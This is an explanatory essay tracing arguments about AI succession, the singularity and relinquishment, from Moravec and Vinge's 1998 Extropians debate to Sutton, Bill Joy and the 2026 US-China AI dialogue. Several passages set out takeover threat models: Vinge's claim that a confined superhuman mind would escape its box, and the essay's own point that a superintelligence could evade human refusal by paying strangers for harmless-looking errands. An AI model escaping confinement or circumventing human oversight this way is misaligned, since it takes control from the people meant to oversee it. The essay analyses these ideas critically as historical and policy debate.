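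In the 1990s most objections to the factual claim were about whether machines could ever think as well as people. The Futurist reported that other experts expected this to take centuries, if it happened at all. That objection is much weaker now. A better one is that people could decide not to build superior machines, or could build them and keep control. Moravec replied that people like him were "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", and de Garis that there would be too much money and military rivalry involved to stop. These are good reasons to think stopping would be hard, but they do not show that it is impossible, and de Garis's own forecast depends on half of humanity trying to stop it.

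The value claim rests on the comparison with children. Ordinary children take over as their parents grow old, but these machines might push aside people in the middle of their lives, along with their actual children. Moravec answered that the robots would preserve us better than our biological children could, by recreating us. This will not reassure anyone who doubts that a simulated copy would be them. He also expected the successors to stay decent, because immortal beings have long memories and cheats would find no partners. But a reputation for honesty is useful mainly in dealings with those who have something to trade, and by then people would have very little. Moravec also thought Darwinian selection would gradually rewrite the successors' basic principles, so their descendants might share few of our values. Cosmists could accept even that, because what matters to them is that something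 greater exists.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, said *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, according to Platt. Reading Moravec also helped alarm Bill Joy. The young Yudkowsky, however, initially put the singularity ahead of humanity.

### The successor argument in 2025 and 2026

The most prominent defender of this view now is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in March 2025. That September he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. He argued that no government or organisation decides for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

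The last step needs more support than Sutton gave it. The cleverest people do not run most countries, and a machine that wanted nothing for itself might never try to run one. Patel nevertheless accepted all four steps and argued about whether to welcome the result. Sutton suggested that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, or to be horrified. Patel replied that kinship does very little to settle whether to welcome them, because the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton said the present state of the world was pretty bad, which made him open to change. Patel answered that a Russian who was sick of the tsar should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks offered before backing them.

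Patel wanted people to give AI good values, as parents do with children, without planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to give. Patel thought not, but said that parents who disagree about morality can still teach a child to be honest and refuse to do harm. This is less than Moravec wanted to build into his firms. It may be easier to agree on, but it doesn't settle how to make those values last.

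It is hard to tell how many people agree with Sutton. A *Wall Street Journal* essay of October 2025, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, describes his view as a niche position with some influential believers. It includes Google co-founder Larry Page among them because he argued that digital life is a desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. In *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) reports one unnamed guest's paraphrase of a Silicon Valley dinner host, who congratulated his guests on belonging to the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. Thelot (2026), one of the critics, describes such hopes in *The AI Apocalypse* as a techno-utopian dream that today's enthusiasts inherited from Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

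Sutton also told Patel that any change should be voluntary. A guarantee of this would answer the Terrans, but Sutton's argument starts from the premise that nobody is in charge of humanity's future. If so, nobody can promise people who oppose the change that others will hold off.

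## Vinge's singularity and the Extropians' 1998 discussion of it

More than thirty years before Sutton, Vernor Vinge thought that nobody could stop the singularity, for a reason close to Sutton's premise that nobody is in charge of humanity's future. Vinge (1993) gave this reason in *Technological Singularity*, which began as a talk at a NASA symposium. He expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He thought it might come from a computer, a large network together with its users, very close links between people and machines, or biology.

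Vinge argued by analogy that progress would become much faster once machines surpassed human intelligence. Natural selection can test a change only by letting animals live or die with it, whereas people can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such tests much faster than a brain could bring a similar speedup and set off the intelligence explosion that Good had described. Vinge thought science fiction writers had felt the effect first, because they could no longer work out what should happen in stories set only a few decades ahead.

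### Bans, locked rooms and built-in rules

Vinge thought that progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it, because each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that forbids an advance therefore only ensures that someone else gets it first. This is a strong argument against one country stopping alone, but it is weaker when governments stop together and can inspect each other, because then none of them loses by holding back. Vinge does not discuss inspection, which Drexler had earlier judged nearly hopeless.

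Drexler thought that people could confine a superhuman machine and use its results safely. Vinge disagreed, and asked his readers to imagine being locked in their own homes, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He was sure they would find a way out within a few years of their own time. At that ratio, ten years of planning would take the masters about five minutes. This prisoner has only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind of human quality that runs very fast. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind, not just a faster one. He doubted that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would reach any human insight in a thousand years.

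Even with centuries to plan, a prisoner who could give only one yes-or-no answer a week might still achieve nothing. But a machine confined that tightly would be of little use, so its owners would have a reason to loosen the restrictions.

Vinge also used competition to argue against building rules into the machine's mind. He thought rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competitors would build the more dangerous kind. He offered no evidence for this, and it isn't obviously true. Most firms would not hire a brilliant accountant who might steal from them, and customers may likewise pay more for a machine they can trust. The argument is stronger for armies under time pressure, and for rules that protect people other than the buyer.

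Vinge thought that humanity might die out if all three precautions failed, but he could also imagine a worse outcome, in which minds of roughly human ability were used as parts of devices or of larger minds. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be quite humanlike, but so dedicated to one task that we would put them in a mental hospital. Moravec had few qualms about making robots that enjoy serving, but Vinge feared that such servants might be the closest thing to people left.

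Vinge thought people could still influence the singularity by choosing its starting conditions, much as small things trigger even the largest avalanche. But he thought they might not know which nudge was the right one.

### Amplified people

One possible nudge was intelligence amplification, which Vinge thought would be much easier than building a separate AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing the human brain. He proposed human-computer teams in chess tournaments, software that lets a group work almost as a single organism, and implants that connect nerves to electronics. He thought even a 100-bit-per-second link into the brain would greatly help stroke victims. He also suggested giving the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures, which might produce animals with extra senses.

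Vinge had hoped that some ways of amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer, since amplification at least lets people take part in what happens. But he was sure only that they might give humanity more options. Amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have also led people to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one.

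How sinister the elite becomes depends on how quickly everyone else gets the same tools, and this varies greatly among Vinge's projects. Billions of people now use the internet, which he counted as intelligence amplification, but few people outside clinical trials have brain implants that let them operate a computer.

### Thirty-four invitations

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much to test any single claim, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. His announcement, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998), set a limit of 1,500 words. Thirteen people replied. Those who did not included Good, Moravec, Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

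Vinge answered the comments, and anyone on the Extropians' list could join the discussion for two weeks from 6 September 1998. According to Hanson's *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19* (1998), Vinge had warned that teaching might make his replies slow or brief. Hanson opened the debate in *Singularity discussion has begun* (1998) by asking people to state their claims clearly before arguing about them, and to offer evidence instead of declaring beliefs.

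The commenters disagreed widely. The novelist David Brin trusted open information and mutual accountability, while Bostrom expected a superintelligence to keep its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake. Hanson doubted that greater intelligence would speed up progress as much as Vinge thought, and Yudkowsky said his first allegiance was to the singularity.

### Broderick on scarcity and death

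Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who called the singularity "the Spike", was the most hopeful about ordinary human life. He suggested that people might have little reason to steal if a machine at home could assemble whatever they wanted, and might no longer need to fear disease or death if they could rewrite their own DNA. He also wondered whether he was only expecting from a machine what other people expect from God.

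Broderick was surest of his views on death. To people who told him that life would lose its sweetness without it, he replied that nobody thinks freedom requires a class of slaves, or that healthy people can enjoy their health only because others are dying of cancer. He also thought a century was far too short, because people spend a quarter of it learning the basics of being human and lose another quarter or more to failing health. He expected that some people would waste a longer life and that others would find it unbearable and end it, a choice he thought everyone else should respect.

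Vinge agreed, with a reservation. He could imagine living for a thousand years, or even ten thousand, but to live for a million he would have to become something much greater than he was. As he had explained in the 1993 essay, a mind that never grows would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, while one that does grow may eventually feel little kinship with the person it used to be. He did not object to this change, but it means that wanting simply to go on living could lead to much the same result as wanting superintelligence.

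Broderick's argument about scarcity applies better to theft than to tyranny. Cheap goods remove one motive for violence, but status and power over others remain scarce because one person can gain them only at another's expense. The abundance also helps only people who have such a machine or whose neighbours share with them.

### More's surge

Max More accepted that people would eventually build machines as intelligent as themselves, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow almost automatically or that it would transform the world within weeks.

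More argued that a human-level mind running at very high speed would still have to carry out experiments and wait for the results. He also pointed out that scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not yet used it to make themselves much cleverer, and he saw no reason why an AI of the same ability should do better. He thought a few fast minds would make little difference, while millions working together would bring impressively swift improvements but not a sudden break with the past.

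An AI might do better because its designers can inspect and edit its program and test changes on a spare copy, which people cannot easily do with their own brains. Software is also easy to copy, so a few fast minds could become millions once somebody had enough computers to run them.

More's second doubt, which has held up better, was that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to change the world, and would have to work mostly at their pace. If it designed a new drug in an afternoon, somebody would still have to make the drug, find volunteers and wait months for side effects to appear. More's own example was the office computer, which businesses had used for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work around it. He therefore expected a "Surge", with faster change than before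 but no singularity. Its size would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. He allowed that physical change could be much quicker if advanced robots and nanotechnology came before superintelligence.

Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, similarly argued that a small group that raced ahead of everybody else would still need supplies, and protection from the people it had outraged. Vinge thought the group would soon have its own infrastructure and would not depend much on those who stayed behind. Who is right depends on whether robots can run mines, power stations and factories without human help.

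More's argument gives a good reason to expect slower change but a poor reason to expect people to keep control. A superintelligence's need for human cooperation protects people only if they can recognise what they are helping and refuse. It could pay a hundred strangers to run errands that each look harmless. In Moravec's scenario, robot firms get money and cooperation as More describes, by pleasing their customers, but the human race still ends up in retirement.

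### Would software keep up?

Vinge took More's scepticism further and imagined someone in 2050 explaining why human-level AI had never arrived. The explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. A program with a million times the power of some early computer would be only twice as effective as one with a thousand times that power. Vinge did not claim that this was true. He meant that large systems might keep failing because of their complexity, with the Y2K problem, the coming failure of programs that stored years as two digits, as the first famous example.

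Vinge said he would bet on failure if programmers went on specifying exactly what each system should do. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods for very powerful hardware, he thought the singularity was probably on its way, and that in ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the strongest systems. He forecast the method well, though not quite the date. Developers now train the leading AI systems, which are very large neural networks, instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and they often cannot predict what a system will do.

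The speed of the change was harder to settle. In *Singularity*, a message to the list, Hanson (1998) noted that most thoughtful people would accept that almost any change could happen over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected this one within a few years. As far as Hanson could tell, Vinge's argument was that progress speeds up when the processors that produce it get faster. Hanson objected that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster in the past century without much effect on the rate of progress.

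The programmer Hal Finney answered Hanson in one of 15 posts that Hanson picked out from the debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Finney suggested that computers might not matter until they passed a threshold. If their total power grew to thousands and then millions of times that of all human brains, and their methods were as good as ours, problem-solving might grow in proportion. He worried about "social shear", with some people pushing ahead as fast as they could, others hanging back and a third group trying to hold society together. Hanson replied that there have always been more new ideas than society could use. Even on Finney's assumptions, he expected the total to double perhaps every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

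Bostrom (1998) proposed a way around the software problem in *Singularity*, a post on what he called the nanotech-uploading argument. He argued that nanotechnology would make uploads possible on enormously fast computers, so nobody would need to discover how to program a superintelligence. In a message also titled *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) liked that this avoided most people's reasons for thinking superintelligence impossible. He added that the uploads would be only faster, not wiser, though they would still be superhuman to everyone outside.

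In the same message, Vinge ranked the scenarios in a list dated 15 September 1998, after remarking that betting was "really foolish now". His first was a very hard takeoff arising from "fine-grained distribution", by which he seems to have meant huge numbers of small, connected computers. His second was that no singularity would happen because people would never learn to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with Metaman, the idea that human society and its machines are merging into one large organism. He thought Metaman would probably bring a very gentle takeoff.

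Vinge had told More that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one, though he thought a different outcome was more likely. He gave no probabilities, so his list doesn't show how much more likely he considered the first scenario than the second. The strongest systems of the 2020s have come mostly from large, centralised data centres, which is not the route he thought most likely.

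Vinge now reduced his concept to two claims: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and progress after that would be harder to understand than in the past. Neither claim is about how fast the change would happen. Hanson wrote "O.K. Uncle" and concluded that Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about timing and that the attempt at a focused discussion had failed. He was right that Vinge had given no argument about timing. The comparison with natural selection makes a hard takeoff imaginable, but it gives no basis for deciding whether the change would take weeks or decades.

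### Would it want to rule?

The physicist Michael Nielsen doubted that a superintelligence would be a Dominant AI, which he defined as one that seizes control of every area where people think their own dominance matters. Most of the others took such dominance for granted. Nielsen argued that very intelligent beings may have neither the wish nor the ability to run other people's lives, and gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president.

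Feynman did, however, work on the atomic bomb. A brilliant mind with no wish to rule can still be very useful to a government that wants to rule, so an AI could contribute to misuse or the concentration of power without any ambition of its own. Feynman is also weak evidence about machines, because his lack of interest in politics was a human trait, and the builders of an AI might give it quite different aims.

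Nielsen's better comparison was with bacteria. Humans and bacteria could both be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what dominance means, and each exploits the other. A superintelligence might likewise want something that people do not seriously compete for. Vinge found this plausible. He suggested that superhuman minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where their parts could exchange signals at higher rates, or that people might mistake them for a force of nature. Unfortunately, he added, "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck on Earth.

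People probably would not fare as well as bacteria. Bacteria survive human hostility because they are extremely numerous, live almost everywhere and evolve quickly. Humans have none of these advantages over a machine, and large animals that compete with people for land have fared much worse than bacteria.

Nielsen also denied that the future beyond a superintelligence was unknowable, since even a dominant machine would be bound by the laws of physics. It could not signal faster than light or copy an unknown quantum state. These limits are real but not very comforting, because a machine could win a war without breaking them. In the posts by Finney and colleagues, Finney used more everyday examples. A butterfly understands nothing about people, yet it does well to avoid large animals, and fleas have long thrived on us. People might predict a few simple things about superintelligences in the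 same way. But such rules work only until the stronger party changes its behavior, as people did when they began using insecticide on fleas.

Vinge offered bacteria as a gentler model in an essay he wrote in 1996 for a British science fiction convention and attached to his replies. He wrote that people who fear posthumans usually think of how humans treat animals, or of evolution as a fight in which the loser dies. Bacteria exchange genes across very different types, so a losing strain may contribute something to a later solution, and they have preserved such solutions for about four billion years. When oxygen poisoned the air, the bacteria that could not tolerate it survived by retreating into niches.

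Vinge's other model was companies, which compete and fail. Few people die as a result, and others can use a failed company's knowledge. He imagined billions of linked minds, many of them superhuman, that would merge to work on a hard problem and later split into smaller ones. The losers of a competition would remain participants.

In both models, however, it is mainly knowledge that survives. A bankrupt company's patents go to a buyer, while its employees need other jobs or somebody to support them. Minds that can merge might do well in Vinge's world, but he did not explain what would happen to people who cannot or do not want to merge. He admitted that this world was still frightening because it undermines the idea of a lasting self.

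### Sandberg on leaders and followers

Anders Sandberg asked who would get the new technology, and whether it would spread faster than a leader pulled ahead. If knowledge builds on itself and every group grows exponentially, the differences between groups grow exponentially too. In the extreme case, one small group would have complete technological dominance.

Sandberg listed several things that work against this. Scientists publish their results for anyone to read. Trade gives even an advanced group a reason to teach its customers, because educated customers make better partners. New inventions had also been spreading faster and faster. In the 1980s, Swedes called the mobile phone *yuppie-nalle*, the yuppie's teddy bear, because almost nobody else owned one, but by 1998 it was no longer a sign of status. Sandberg acknowledged, however, that advanced knowledge may circulate mostly among people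 who already have some to trade, and that Swedes could buy a phone without knowing how to build one.

Sandberg also thought that knowledge had become too specialised for a small group to lead in everything. He estimated that the smallest group that could keep developing technology indefinitely was probably between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. If so, a gang or a rich individual probably could not do it alone, but the United States or China might, since both are much larger than a small nation. A superintelligence might also replace the specialists that a small group lacked. Sandberg acknowledged that he had assumed little about amplified intelligence, and that it could either spread power or concentrate it.

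As a hypothetical example, suppose one project is *L* months ahead of its rival and the capability of both doubles every *T* months. The leader is then 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as the rival. With a six-month lead and a doubling time of twelve months, that is about 1.4 times. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. To bring the ratio back to 1.4, the rival would have to copy each advance within about two weeks. So technology that spreads as fast as mobile phones did may still spread far too slowly in a hard takeoff.

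Even an advantage of 64 times would not automatically give the leader control, because capability at research or planning is not the same as power over other people. Sandberg set demanding conditions for a dominant technology, meaning one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else:

- No other technology can stop it in practice, and neither can simple methods such as hiding or infiltration.
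- The owner is far enough ahead to prevent others from developing the same technology or a competing one.
- The owner can detect anybody who tries.
- The owner is clearly willing to use it for domination, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

Nuclear weapons failed this test, because the United States was the only country that had them for four years and still could not control their development elsewhere. Sandberg thought that superintelligence and nanotechnology would probably fail it too, since nobody would develop them in isolation from earlier research, rival groups and prototypes.

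The first three conditions, however, are partly technical problems, which a superintelligence might be good at solving. It might find hidden laboratories that human inspectors would miss. The fourth is a matter of will, and the historical record is only modestly reassuring, because American leaders in the late 1940s had few bombs and had to consider a large Soviet army in Europe. A government with a longer lead and less to fear might decide differently.

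Some participants had already thought about taking the lead themselves. In *Singularity mailing list*, den Otter (1998), who had evidently understood More's point about money, proposed that the group watch the relevant technologies closely and acquire wealth "by any effective means" to set up its own superintelligence laboratory.

### Two states and the final hours

Vinge agreed with much of what Sandberg wrote. He expected new technology to become so good and so easy to install that even the owners of expensive old equipment would have to switch. Pockets of backwardness everywhere, perhaps varying from block to block within a city, might then replace the world's poor regions. He also agreed that a war with weapons of mass destruction would probably have little effect on technical progress, though he thought people in the 1990s were too relaxed about the chance of one.

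Vinge was more afraid of a hard takeoff during an arms race. He imagined two states with military programmes to build a superintelligence, each convinced that whoever finished first would win for good. They would spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race would shrink to a last few hours in which "very big chances are taken". He thought this might be "a real extinction event".

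Vinge left the reader to imagine what risks a government might take. A government that believes its rival will finish tonight has a reason to skip the remaining tests, switch on a machine it does not trust, or attack. Gubrud had described a similar pressure on states with assemblers, but in his scenario people died in the war itself. In Vinge's version, a machine that one state turned on too early could kill everybody on both sides even if the two states never fought.

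Sandberg's doubts about dominant technologies would remove the danger only if both governments shared them. Even a false belief that the first to finish wins everything can start the race, provided the finish is close and sudden. If capability doubles once a year, a government that discovers it is a month behind has time to think, and its rival is only about 6 per cent more capable. After a hard takeoff begins, however, a month may be too long to wait.

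### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the United States and China, the two countries most likely to run such a race, agreed to talk about it. After President Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and provide a channel for reporting incidents.

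The name of the talks is misleading because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general. It does not mean that the negotiators plan to discuss a mind far beyond human ability. The Chinese statement calls the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several analysts' views on what the channel might be for. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent that breaks into websites or other online systems in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution,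 a research organisation in Washington, gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

This could prevent one kind of disaster that Vinge's story leaves out, in which a government mistakes a runaway program for a deliberate attack and retaliates, but it does much less to address the race. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. Under roughly those conditions, both sides have a reason to hurry. McGuire also thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow, though he expected talks to help each government understand the risks.

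By 11 November the plans had grown slightly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). They were still setting up the warning channel. Shared testing methods are more relevant to Vinge's fear than the warning channel, since they might make either side less likely to switch on something it does not understand. But a government that thought it had only hours left could skip the tests, and its rival would not learn from a warning about an accident how close that government was to finishing. Both sides would still have to rely on spies to find that out, unless they agreed to let each other inspect their most advanced work. Triolo thought that even the warning channel would last only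 if it protected sensitive information.

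## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research, and the replies

Vinge thought that even terrified governments would carry on, because anyone who stopped would fall behind. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April issue of *Wired*, Bill Joy (2000) nevertheless argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics had become so dangerous that people should give up some of the research. He called this policy relinquishment.

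Joy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology, because software he wrote as a student had grown into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and he later worked on the programming language Java. He dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind, in a hotel bar during a conference run by the technology writer George Gilder. Joy had always regarded intelligent robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil, who thought they were close. Joy now expected computers to reach human-level power in about thirty years. He had spent twenty years trying to make software reliable, with limited success, and he doubted that people would do better with machines that copy themselves.

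### Why knowledge seemed more dangerous than uranium

A country needs rare materials, closely guarded information and large plants to build a nuclear weapon. Joy noted that chemical and biological weapons programmes had also tended to be large. He expected the new technologies to put comparable destruction within reach of individuals and small groups, who would not need large facilities or rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction.

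The attacker's budget would not limit the damage either, because a single replicator can copy itself into billions, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Governments had developed most twentieth-century weapons in their own laboratories, but companies would develop these technologies for sale. Joy thought they would not profit from publicising the dangers.

Joy took his example of a lone attacker from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a plague in revenge. Joy thought such an attacker need not be suicidal, because somebody could design a nanotechnological weapon to attack only one region or only people with particular genes.

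However, some things that copy themselves take more than knowledge to make. Anyone who knows how can write a computer virus at a desk, but making a germ to order also takes practical skill, equipment and supplies. Joy's fear of what individuals could do depends on how much of that skill a person can do without, and researchers have since tried to measure this.

### The elite in the Unabomber's manifesto

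Joy's other fear came from a passage quoted in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He found its reasoning disturbing before he learned that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered him criminally insane but saw "some merit" in this one argument.

Kaczynski assumes that machines can do everything better than people. People might then let the machines make more and more decisions because the results are better. Eventually society would become too complicated for people to run, and they could not switch the machines off without killing themselves. This would happen without anyone handing over power or any machine seizing it.

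Alternatively, a few people might keep control. An ordinary person might still run a car or a home computer, while "a tiny elite" controlled the large systems. The elite would have better means of controlling everybody else and no need for their work. A ruthless elite might exterminate them, while a more humane one might persuade them to have fewer children until they died out. A kind elite would feed everybody, provide wholesome hobbies and treat the dissatisfied until they were content, which Kaczynski thought would reduce people to the status of domestic animals.

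Drexler had made a similar argument in 1986 about states that no longer need their people. Kaczynski added the possibility of a benevolent elite, whose subjects are safe and perhaps happy but have no say. His account of people drifting into dependence also resembles the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025.

In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, the engineer Toth-Fejel (2000) answered the passage almost line by line. He objected that Kaczynski had overlooked the possibility that people who understood intelligence well enough to build it could also increase their own. He thought people could refuse to depend on machines, as the Amish do, and he mocked the idea that technology favours elites by pointing to the internet. Above all, he accused both Kaczynski and Joy of measuring people by the work they do, whereas he believed every person is valuable simply for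 existing.

Toth-Fejel is right about what people are worth, but their worth protects them only if the elite agrees. The Amish example is also less reassuring than it looks, because the Amish can live without much modern technology only thanks to a larger society that defends the country and lets them keep their land. Kaczynski's elite might do neither.

### What Joy wanted people to give up

Joy rejected two other proposed solutions. He argued that leaving for space would abandon most people on Earth, and that the danger might follow the emigrants. Active shields, Drexler's automated defences, might, like a faulty immune system, attack the biosphere they were supposed to protect. Joy also thought nobody could build adequate shields in time, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threat.

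Joy's remaining option was to limit "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", but he did not list which kinds or say where to draw the line. He evidently did not want to end all genetic engineering, since he thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing.

Joy modeled his proposal on the way countries gave up biological weapons. The United States had stopped developing them unilaterally, partly because terrorists and hostile states could easily copy a weapon that had been hard to invent. International conventions on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy wanted a similar system of checks on a far larger scale, covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to open their work to inspectors in return for new protection of their intellectual property. Scientists would take something like a doctor's oath and report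 colleagues who broke it, even if they suffered greatly for doing so.

The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, and the convention has no inspectors to catch violations. The United States had also given up only biological weapons, not microbiology as a whole. Joy admitted that the new technologies do not divide neatly into military and commercial uses, so his inspectors would often have to judge what a researcher intended to do with equipment and results that could serve either.

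Joy's two fears also call for opposite remedies. To stop a lone attacker, somebody must watch a very large number of laboratories and computers. These inspectors would know what every company was working on and could decide who may continue, which could help them become the tiny elite he feared. Joy expected people to resist the loss of privacy, but he did not explain how they would keep the inspectors under control.

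In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, a Wired interview from late 2003, Joy was still talking about building a technological utopia while worrying about an apocalypse.

### Kurzweil's case for narrower limits

Kurzweil agreed with much of Joy's warning but not with his remedy. He had first told Joy about the dangers, and when Joy collected estimates of humanity's chances, Kurzweil gave only "a better than even chance of making it through". In his rebuttal, *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) expected that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb.

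Kurzweil argued that people cannot keep the good parts of a technology and discard the bad, because both rest on the same knowledge. He also quoted Kaczynski, who wrote that progress in medicine depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computing. Kaczynski concluded that people should give up the whole system, while Kurzweil thought they should keep it. Kurzweil said that nanotechnology, for instance, came from countless separate efforts to make things smaller, so a government could not stop it by closing a single project. Giving it up would also mean telling people with cancer that nobody would develop the treatments they were waiting for.

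Kurzweil thought a broad ban would drive research underground, beyond the reach of ethics and regulation, and give terrorists and other irresponsible people "a monopoly on deadly expertise". This is a good argument if the work is cheap and easy to hide, as Joy believed. But somebody in a secret laboratory who ignores a broad ban will ignore a narrow one too. The advantage of a narrow ban is that honest researchers can carry on in the open and work on defences.

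Kurzweil therefore favoured what he called fine-grained relinquishment. One example was a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute that nanotechnologists should not develop anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. Another was Ralph Merkle's broadcast architecture, in which a replicator does not carry the instructions for copying itself and must fetch them from a secure central server, so the copying stops if the server stops sending them. Kurzweil pointed out that living things cannot work this way, so nanotechnology could in one respect be safer than biology.

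The broadcast architecture would help against accidents and careless users, but it would not stop a builder who put the instructions back inside the machine. It would also give enormous power to whoever ran the server. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, technical "immune" responses and computer-assisted police surveillance, and he acknowledged that these would conflict with privacy. He wanted much of what Joy wanted, and described their disagreement as being about how broad the relinquishment should be.

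### More's case for going faster

Max More was much less friendly. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he complained that Joy had ignored twelve years of work by people who took these dangers seriously. (More had not read very carefully himself. He wrote that Joy's alarm began with a conversation between Kurzweil and Moravec, but the other man in the bar was the philosopher John Searle.)

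Max More called relinquishment unworkable because six billion people would never agree to it. Governments had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even though those are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He thought a global ban had practically no chance of success and a partial ban would be worse than none. Responsible people would obey a partial ban and fall behind, leaving the most powerful technology to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He concluded that open societies should move faster and develop defences first.

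More's argument assumes that faster research helps defenders more than attackers. It may, if an open society keeps its lead and uses it for defence. But More also wanted research to be open, and a hostile group that reads the published results gets much of the benefit without doing the research. If an attack is easier to develop than the defence against it, faster research brings the attack sooner.

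More's ethical objection was that delay kills people. He described ageing and death as the "serial extinction" of humanity and thought later generations would be horrified that so few people had tried to stop it. About 60 million people die each year, so if the research would eventually prevent every one of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to about 600 million deaths, or 7.5 per cent of the eight billion people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. Joy could easily have believed that it would, but More thought relinquishment would raise the risk.

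The two men also disagreed about values. More wrote that survival was not enough, and that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved the odds of survival, because people would lose the free search for knowledge and the chance to surpass their limits. A person can reasonably accept such a risk for himself, but it is harder to justify accepting it for everyone else, including people who never wanted to surpass their limits.

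Max More dismissed genetic engineering as an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI. That judgement looks mistaken today, since engineered disease is one of the main misuses that governments and AI companies fear.

### The Proactionary Principle

Max More later turned his reply into a general rule for judging new technologies, in opposition to the precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties. The strong form of that principle requires people to take precautions against a possible harm even before scientists have established the cause, and it places the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. In *The Proactionary Principle*, a draft that followed a 2004 online summit, More instead put the burden on those who want to restrict a technology.

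He had good reasons to object to the strong version. It counts the harm that a new chemical or crop might do but not the harm of going without it, and it sets a stricter standard for artificial dangers than for natural ones. By his account, it would have prevented chlorinated water, X-rays and electricity.

More's replacement grew from seven components to ten by July 2005, although the text of *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) gives the number as nine. Decision-makers should use explicit forecasts and disinterested experts, count the lost benefits of a ban, and match any restriction to the probability and size of the harm. They should also set a date for reconsidering the decision and, under a component called triage, deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones. That November, in a message to the Extropians' list also titled *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), More announced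 that the principle was now the centre of a book he was halfway through writing. The writer Kevin Kelly later cut it down to five parts on his site The Technium.

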